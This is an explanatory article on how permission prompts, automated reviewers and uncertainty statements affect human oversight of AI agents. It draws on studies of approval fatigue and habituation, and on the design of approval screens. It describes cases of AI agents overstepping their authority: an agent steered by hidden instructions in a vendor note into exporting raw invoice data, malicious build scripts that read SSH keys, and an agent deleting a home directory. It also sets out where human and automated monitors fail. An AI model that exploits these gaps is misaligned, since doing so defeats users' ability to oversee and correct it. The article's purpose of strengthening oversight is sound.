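# How permission prompts and uncertainty statements affect human oversight of AI agents

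## The three kinds of message and what they ask of a human overseer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, usually over several steps. It can search a mailbox, edit a file or run a program on its user's behalf, whereas a chatbot only answers questions and leaves any action to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within some environment. The model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the task, executes the actions it requests and can hold an action back until a person approves it. Each action the model requests is a tool call.

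A user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but keep anything needed for this year's tax return. The harness gives the model that request and a list of available tools, such as tools for searching, archiving and deleting mail. The model runs a search, then writes a tool call that names the deletion tool and includes a filter for messages from automated senders older than six months. The tool call is structured text, so no mail is deleted unless the harness runs it. The harness can also refuse the call or pause and show it to the user, often according to standing rules (permissions set in advance for a whole class of actions).

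If the harness pauses, the user allows or denies the call. If the user allows it, the harness sends the deletion to the mail server and returns the result to the model, which plans its next step. If the user denies it, the model gets a refusal and the messages are not deleted.

The pause therefore depends on whoever built the harness. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) points out that the protocol cannot enforce this requirement and leaves the consent step to developers.

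Suppose the filter catches 412 messages, and 38 of them are receipts the user will need for the tax return. Deleting those would be overreach, an action beyond what the user authorised.

### Permission prompts, policy-check prompts and uncertainty statements

Three different messages could reach the user at this point. The wording of all three samples below is invented.

A permission prompt might read:

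> The agent wants to delete 412 messages from "Updates". Allow or deny?

This message holds the action until somebody answers, so if the user is at lunch, the deletion waits. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the deletion is a good idea, and the user would see the same box for 412 newsletters as for 412 receipts.

A policy-check prompt might read:

> An automated check flagged this deletion under the rule "keep tax records": 38 of the 412 messages look like receipts. Allow or deny?

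The action is again on hold until the user decides, but this time a rule or an automated reviewer (a model that vets actions in place of a person) has flagged the deletion, which gives the user a reason to be suspicious. How suspicious the user should be depends on how often the check is wrong and how common harmful actions are.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that tracks which data an agent's files came from, and tested it on 240 scripted decision points. It raised alerts on 107 of the 120 violations and 5 of the 120 harmless actions, so about 95% of its alerts were correct. Violations are presumably much rarer in real use than in this test. If 1% of actions were violations and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about 18% of its alerts would be correct, and a user who had learned this from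 experience would have some reason to approve the next flagged action without checking it.

An uncertainty statement might read:

> I sorted 412 messages as newsletters. I am about 80% sure that none of them is a receipt.

An uncertainty statement consists of words, numbers or marks that tell the user how likely a system is to be wrong. It need not pause the agent, which may have already deleted an email by the time the user reads the statement. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 in 100 of the claims a well-calibrated system makes at 80% confidence are true. The user still has to turn that number into a decision. A one-in-five chance of losing a receipt matters a good deal if deletion is permanent, but hardly at all if deleted mail stays in a bin for a month.

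Products can mix these messages, for instance by printing a confidence figure inside a permission prompt, but the messages still serve separate functions. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy drawn from a review of nine agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screens, and refined with eight practitioners. It puts permission to proceed under user control, along with the stop and pause functions, and puts the model's uncertainty under explainability, along with descriptions of the agent's reasoning. Because the functions differ, an experiment on how people read confidence figures may not predict whether they will read a permission prompt that they must answer before the work can be finished.

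### The approver's place among the user's roles

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels of autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each level takes its name from the role left to the user:

1. The operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. The collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
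3. The consultant supplies preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
4. The approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, a failure that halts the work, or a consequential action that needs a sign-off.
5. The observer can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for rating companies' internal agents, traces the idea of such a scale to Sheridan and Verplank's earlier ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues add the argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe the same model with the same tools on the same computer at all five levels, changing only the user's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions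 and benchmarks, also treats autonomy and capability as separate.

The user acts as an approver at level 4, the second most autonomous level on this scale, even though a permission prompt can feel like tight control. Agents at lower levels also ask for sign-offs, but their users take part in the planning and know what the agent is trying to do. A level-4 agent may show its plan for transparency without asking for comments, so a prompt can be the user's first real contact with the work in an hour.

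Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of this level. They also observe that if one simple approval is enough to let a level-4 agent do something dangerous, its risks are close to those of a level-5 agent, which needs no approval. That seems right, and it means the value of the approver's role depends almost entirely on what the approver does between seeing the prompt and clicking.

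### Notice, understand, judge, intervene in time

Four things have to go well in that interval.

The user has to notice the message, and displaying it on the screen doesn't guarantee that. Users pay less attention to a message they have seen repeatedly (habituation), and when there are many requests, they tend to approve them without examining them (approval fatigue). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch to a mode that approves everything because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

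The user then has to understand what will happen. Hossain and colleagues break this into knowing what the user originally allowed, what exactly the agent is about to do, and how earlier steps connect the two. They argue that a conventional prompt covers only the pending action, and only part of it. Their example is an agent told to send an auditor summary totals only. Midway through the task, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. Because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, nobody could see the problem from the prompt alone. The inbox case is similar but milder. The prompt's "412 messages" is accurate, but a user who reads it carefully still learns nothing about the receipts.

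Judging is the step from understanding to a decision. A user may see that 38 messages look like receipts and still allow the deletion, assuming the agent has checked. Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. The opposite error, denying a harmless deletion out of general unease, does less harm in any one case, but an agent is useless if the user never approves anything.

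Finally, the user has to decide while the decision can still change the outcome. A permission prompt allows for this because the agent waits for an answer before acting. With an uncertainty statement, the user may have to find the stop control while the agent is working, or undo the damage afterwards if it can be undone, which doesn't depend on the message. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that designers choose whether an action needs a person's approval, but whether it can be reversed depends on the action itself. For example, a user can restore an archived message with a click but can't take back a sent email.

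Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses many of the same points. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. After the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

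An agent that tidies a private inbox would normally fall outside both groups. Where the article does apply, awareness may be a weak remedy for automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

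### Measuring how well people decide

The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that reviewers approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for instance, participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt, depending on the permission setup. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, authorised actions that reviewers approve.

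Neither rate means much without the other. A reviewer who denies everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero, and so does an interface so alarming that every reviewer does the same. Hossain and colleagues report the two rates together for this reason. Overall accuracy is not an adequate substitute, because if one action in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. Logs from deployed coding agents show how often people approve actions, but usually nobody has labelled which actions were harmful, so neither rate can be calculated from them.

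Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. It converts the unsafe and legitimate approval rates into two more informative quantities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. For agents, a hit is a harmful action denied, and a false alarm is a harmless action denied. The hit rate H is one minus the unsafe approval rate, and the false-alarm rate F is one minus the legitimate approval rate.

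The theory assumes that every request leaves the reviewer with some impression of danger. Impressions vary from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for harmful actions sits higher on the scale than an equally wide curve for harmless ones. The reviewer denies whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Two formulas recover the hidden quantities:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

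The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones, with zero meaning no better than chance. The criterion is the position of the threshold, which is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to deny and negative when the reviewer denies readily.

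We can apply this to real counts from the user study by Hossain and colleagues. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, judged six harmful and six harmless actions each. One interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The most elaborate one restated the user's original instruction and described the combined effect of the agent's steps. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published counts, pooled over the 20 people in each group.

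| Reviewer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | strongly negative |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | strongly positive |
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

(At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before they calculate. The first two rows assume such an adjustment.)

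Unsafe approvals fell by 31 points between the two interfaces. The volunteers with the fuller display were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but they were also more willing to deny requests. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.26 and only the criterion had moved to 0.19, the unsafe approval rate would still have dropped to about 33%, though the legitimate approval rate would also have fallen, to about 79%. Caution alone could therefore have produced the larger part of the improvement. This split is rough because each group had only 20 people, and half of the requests were harmful, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious.

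## How repeated prompts lose people's attention

A developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent needs permission to list the files in a folder, so a box appears with the command and two buttons. The developer reads the command, sees that it is harmless and allows it. A minute later the box appears again for a command to run the test, and then for one to install a package the project already uses. The developer allows both.

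By the thirtieth permission prompt, reading has never changed the developer's answer. Reading takes a few seconds and breaks the developer's concentration, while clicking gets the agent working again immediately. So the developer starts to skim, then recognises the prompt by its shape and position on the screen, and eventually clicks without reading. If the thirty-first prompt is for deleting the project's database, it looks almost the same as the others, so the developer could approve it without noticing the difference.

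This is habituation, and it can happen to careful people. Suppose one prompt in 200 is harmful and it takes five seconds to read a prompt properly. The developer would then spend nearly 17 minutes reading for each harmful action caught. That time is well spent if the action would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. Either way, the developer has to read every prompt and may go weeks without catching anything harmful.

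Approval fatigue also leads people to click through prompts, but it depends more on the number of requests than habituation does. A developer with 200 requests to answer in a morning may approve them without checking, even if every prompt looks different. Changing how prompts look might reduce habituation, while reducing fatigue probably requires fewer requests. Researchers can't tell the two apart in most studies, because both reduce attention as prompts accumulate.

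### Phones, browsers and consent forms

Researchers measured these effects on other kinds of dialog long before agents existed. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions that varied along three dimensions. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell explain that people had become used to dialogs that offer no real choice, presumably the licence agreements that come with most software. People were more likely to accept a dialog blindly the more it resembled one of those.

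If that is right, people can already be habituated to a dialog they have never seen. They have probably had years of practice with similar dialogs before they see an agent's permission prompt, which also has a short text and a button that lets them get on with their work.

In 2012, an Android phone listed the permissions an app wanted on the last page before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users for *Android Permissions* (2012), and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people tend to overstate how careful they are, the researchers also watched 25 users look for and install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers didn't mention permissions, and they asked each person what had been on the page after the person had passed it. Of the 24 people they could count, four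 had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew from earlier installations that the page listed them, and ten did not know that it did.

Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. One participant had worried about apps that asked for her location until so many asked that she no longer cared. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning at the time, and Felt and colleagues cautiously suggest that warning fatigue was the reason. That explanation fits the three who stopped reading well, but not the ten people who had never noticed the list, two of whom had taken the page for legal terms.

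*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a much larger study, found more encouraging results. It used Chrome and Firefox data to track how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings. The table shows the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site anyway. An SSL warning means the browser could not verify the site's identity.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
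| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. They overrode SSL warnings far more often, and those often came from harmless faults, such as a badly configured server. We'd expect roughly this pattern if people learn how reliable each kind of warning is.

The gap between the browsers on SSL warnings is harder to explain. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt found some evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see more often, and they mention fatigue as one possible cause of Chrome's high clickthrough rate. But they also describe a user who encounters two sites with SSL errors, leaves one and visits the other nine times. Firefox would show that user two warnings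 and record a clickthrough rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten and record 90%, although the user made the same choices in both browsers.

Chrome users also paid some attention to warnings. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate, a difference that is hard to explain if nobody read them.

People may also accept cookie banners out of preference or convenience. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomised the banners that people saw and found that they accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did nothing to push them. When banners hid some options behind extra clicks, people were much more likely to choose whatever was easiest to reach. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested the position of the notice, the type of choice and the wording in three experiments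 with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. A high acceptance rate can therefore reflect a banner's layout as much as visitors' fatigue.

Designers can also try to slow habituation by changing a warning's appearance each time. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) studied such "polymorphic" warnings with functional MRI, a scan that tracks brain activity, and reported that they reduce habituation in the brain. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite that study as evidence that repeated warnings receive less attention over time. However, a stronger brain response does not necessarily lead to a better decision. If a prompt's contents are nearly always harmless, a new colour or layout gives the user no new reason to read them.

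### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated reviewer would replace most of the prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them reflexively.

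A high approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped paying attention to prompts. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who denies every harmful prompt and no others approves 99.5%. Users who approve 97% of the same prompts must be denying some harmless ones.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer reads the prompts. Two reviewers could each approve 970 of the same 1,000 prompts, five of which request harmful actions. One reads every prompt and denies the five harmful actions, plus 25 others because there is a better way to do the job. The other denies 30 at random without reading any, so each harmful action has a 97% chance of getting through. The approval rate would prove that harmful actions were getting through only if more than 3% of all prompts requested them, because a reviewer who denies 3% can't have stopped more than that.

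The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands. The mix of people who still saw prompts may also have changed, much as Firefox's stored exceptions changed its clickthrough rate. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

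Those two numbers are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate because they describe people who took steps to avoid being asked. A developer who runs the agent on a disposable machine may have good reason to avoid the prompts, though. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they clearly can say no, although a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does.

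### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need prompts they already know are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was presented as a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

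Only 143 testers denied the command, which is 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had denied. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
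| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the software missed, about 5%, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They denied about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with habituation. But about 83% of testers approved the command even near the start, which habituation within the session can't explain. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their daily work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may have seen it but not cared because the project wasn't theirs.

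The browser researchers also worried about that last possibility. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did so. Anthropic's testers had no code of their own at risk, so the 13.6% probably understates how often developers would stop such a command in their own work. But even if real stakes had cut approvals by 30 points, the prompt would have been a weak safeguard, because more than half of the testers would still have let the command through.

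The evidence for a decline over the session is weaker than the evidence for the overall figure. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the command's position or the session's length. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts in an hour than people who read them. The two figures could then differ even if nobody became less attentive.

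The experiment also has no figure for how often testers denied harmless prompts, which is needed to interpret its 86.4% approval rate for unsafe ones. If testers denied 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, as Claude Code's users do with prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) at that point would be z(0.17) − z(0.03), or about 0.93, which is poor but better than chance.

After 50 or more prompts, people may have become barely able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or they may only have become more reluctant to deny anything. The published figures are consistent with both explanations. If people were still denying 3% of harmless prompts by then, their d′, which measures how well they distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones, would have dropped to about 0.24. If they had cut those denials to 0.5%, it would still be 0.93.

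Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product and used the result to justify a change that many customers already wanted. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who follows these tools closely, responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant approval requests won't lead to safe behaviour. But he notes that the software still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

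Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, checking for harm the user had not explicitly requested. The model found serious harm of this kind in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users had something to lose, which partly answers the objection about the test environment. However, they chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

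In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt did much better, approving 55% of harmful actions. But half of the requests they saw were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to everyday use. This rarity may account for part of the difference, but the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and harmful actions, so the size of its effect is unknown.

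### Attention as a limited budget

If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a harmless prompt has a cost even when the reviewer answers it correctly. It leaves less attention for the prompt that matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simulation. A piece of software gives every action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the others to a person. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of prompts already reviewed:

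r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of prompts up to which the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further prompt lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action after 25 prompts, but has a 60% chance after 45 and a 20% chance from 65 onwards. Turan assumed all of these values, including the straight-line decline, and did not fit any of them to data from people.

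The simulation used 125 agent actions. Turan labelled them by hand and deliberately included many hard cases. The table shows how many of the dangerous actions got through at the best setting and when the software sent everything to the reviewer.

| Assumed capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that got through at best share | Dangerous actions that got through when all were sent |
|---|---|---|---|
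| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires, and calls for a study to measure the curve in real people. The simulation is useful mainly for showing that asking more often can reduce safety under assumptions most people would find plausible, but designers can't use it to find the best setting.

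Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, suggests that Turan's assumed reviewer catches far more dangerous actions than real people do. The assumed reviewer catches 20% of them when completely worn out, while the real testers caught about 17% when they had barely started. If those testers are typical, no setting would stop more than about one in six dangerous actions in a system where each one either runs or goes to a person. Choosing the right number of prompts would still help a little, but the larger problem would be that people don't examine even the early ones.

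### Attention that goes to the task

Some of that early inattention may have little to do with repetition. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people an agent to help with three tasks each, drawn from a set of nine. In one task, the participant played a hiring manager choosing the best candidate. The researchers had compromised the agents so that they misled participants. They gave each participant one of three kinds of warning and asked at the end whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

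With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20.0% with a small reminder beside every response, and 25.0% with a dialog that halted the work and required an acknowledgement when the output looked suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly described what had gone wrong.

Participants saw the disclaimer only once, so habituation during the study can't explain why just 24% noticed it. Li and colleagues suggest that people were absorbed in the task, which is plausible and matches what one participant said. However, participants were asked only after the tasks, so anyone who noticed a warning and then forgot it would also be counted as not noticing. The comparison between the warnings is also unreliable, because the design description lists groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the detection rates are reported for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The safer finding is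 that detection was low in all three groups.

Professional developers may direct their attention in a similar way. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions and discarded the rest for reasons such as careless answers. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

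Developers who said they checked an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Code and actions need separate checks, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

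Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful, either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to have made people careless. The researchers raise the possibility that experienced users put their effort into watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which 57% of the sample said they did.

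These findings are all self-reported by developers, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible. The survey also didn't measure how many prompts each person had to answer. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the hypothesis that developers look less closely as requests accumulate in a session.

Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Developers who reviewed code carefully in general showed no such difference, which is some evidence against the explanation that people who inspect diffs are simply more careful. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps because it gives the reviewer something concrete to check before approving.

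## What a prompt says and whether people understand it

A developer who reads a prompt closely can still only judge what is in it, and most permission prompts contain much less than a diff. A prompt for the agent that wants to delete 412 messages could include any of these:

- the name of the action (delete messages)
- its exact arguments, meaning the values the agent passes to the tool (automated senders, older than six months)
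- its effect (412 messages disappear, and 38 of them look like receipts)
- whether the user can undo it (deleted mail stays in the bin for 30 days)
- the user's original instruction (keep anything needed for this year's tax return)
- the relevant history (the agent never searched for receipts before it wrote the filter)
- the reason for it (to clear out old newsletters)

Who wrote each line also matters. The harness can copy the arguments from the tool call, but the agent usually writes the reason and may also write the description of the effect. If the agent has mistaken receipts for newsletters, its description will probably repeat the mistake.

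### Commands that hide their effects

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and their prompts often show the raw command. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, researchers collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Harm had actually occurred in 158 of them, while the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that the researchers judged uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

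One of their examples comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. Only a short fragment in the middle of the script changed the file, and a user who doesn't read shell scripts would struggle to find it.

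A short command can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever `setup.py` contains. A build command can likewise run a script hidden in a malicious package, which might read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The prompt would show only the build command.

Printing the exact command therefore isn't enough. In the Codex example the information is in the command but hard to extract, and in the other two it isn't there at all. A prompt can also mislead when it accurately shows a short command with nothing hidden. In one of the reports, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde stands for that directory in a shell.

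The researchers' solution is a file system, YoloFS, that lets a command run but holds back its changes. It then lists the files the command added, modified, deleted or renamed, so that the user can accept or discard the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before any command opens a file containing one, and the prompt names the file. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, YoloFS held every change for review. The tests don't show whether people judge a list of changed files better than they judge a command, though it seems likely.

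The 290 reports can't show how common uninformative prompts are, because people mostly report serious problems and rarely report uneventful use. The researchers also judged the prompts uninformative themselves, which doesn't measure what the users understood. The 80 cases of automatic approval are even weaker evidence about wording. The researchers argue that uninformative prompts encourage people to approve everything, but having hundreds of prompts to answer would also encourage this.

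People often look at the parts of a prompt that are least informative in these examples. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 32% said they check which file the request names, 25% said they focus on the command or title, and 34% said they skim. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, but that wouldn't have revealed what was inside `setup.py`.

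### Adding the instruction and the history

Some dangers aren't visible from the effect of a single action either. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the request to send a file to the auditor looks harmless to anyone who has forgotten the restriction to summary totals or doesn't know that the agent copied raw rows into the file.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call and its arguments, so a prompt that highlights the recipient could be enough to catch it. They designed an approval screen for both kinds, based on four principles:

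- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted recording of the agent's calls, and the system checks again if the arguments change after the review.
- **Compose the consequence.** A single statement combines the pending action with the history that matters to it.
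- **Keep every claim checkable.** The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The rule about binding is there because the action a person sees in a prompt can differ from the action that runs.

In the invoice case, the statement above the buttons says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to check the transfer against the restriction.

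The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to test this screen and three other interfaces. After two practice rounds each, the volunteers made 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps. The simplest interface was the conventional prompt with its short description. The next added the exact arguments, and a third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of events. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, reorganised according to the four principles.

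| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Adding information accounted for 22.5 points of the total drop in unsafe approvals, and reorganising the same facts accounted for 8.3. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the effect of reorganising at −7.9 points (95% credible interval −19.7 to 3.8). Reorganising may therefore have reduced unsafe approvals substantially, had no effect, or increased them slightly.

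The evidence that reorganising saved time is a little better. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, and the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) barely excludes zero. They still took twice as long as people who saw the short description, and they rated the work considerably more demanding.

The experiment can't show whether the original instruction or the history helped more, because the log interface introduced both at once. A separate test of the monitoring software suggests that the instruction matters. When the monitor had the user's restriction, it caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Without it, the monitor caught 30 violations and raised 15 false alarms. People may not depend on the instruction to the same degree, but someone who didn't know that the user had forbidden sending raw invoice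 rows to an approved auditor would probably have no reason to object.

The consequence screen did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and propose a diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. With only 30 decisions per interface, the lack of a difference could also be due to chance.

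### Better judgement or more caution

Part of the drop in unsafe approvals came from greater caution, as the earlier d′ and c values indicated. Those values follow from the counts of denials. With the short description, volunteers denied 54 of 120 harmful actions and 10 of 120 harmless ones:

- H = 54/120 = 0.450, so z(H) = −0.126
- F = 10/120 = 0.083, so z(F) = −1.383
- d′ = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26
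- c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75

With the consequence screen, they denied 91 of 120 harmful actions and 17 of 120 harmless ones:

- H = 91/120 = 0.758, so z(H) = 0.701
- F = 17/120 = 0.142, so z(F) = −1.073
- d′ = 0.701 − (−1.073) = 1.77
- c = −½ × (0.701 − 1.073) = 0.19

For the two interfaces in between, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.45 with the exact arguments and 1.60 with the log, while the criterion (c) fell from about 0.56 to about 0.35. So at every step, the volunteers became better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and more willing to deny.

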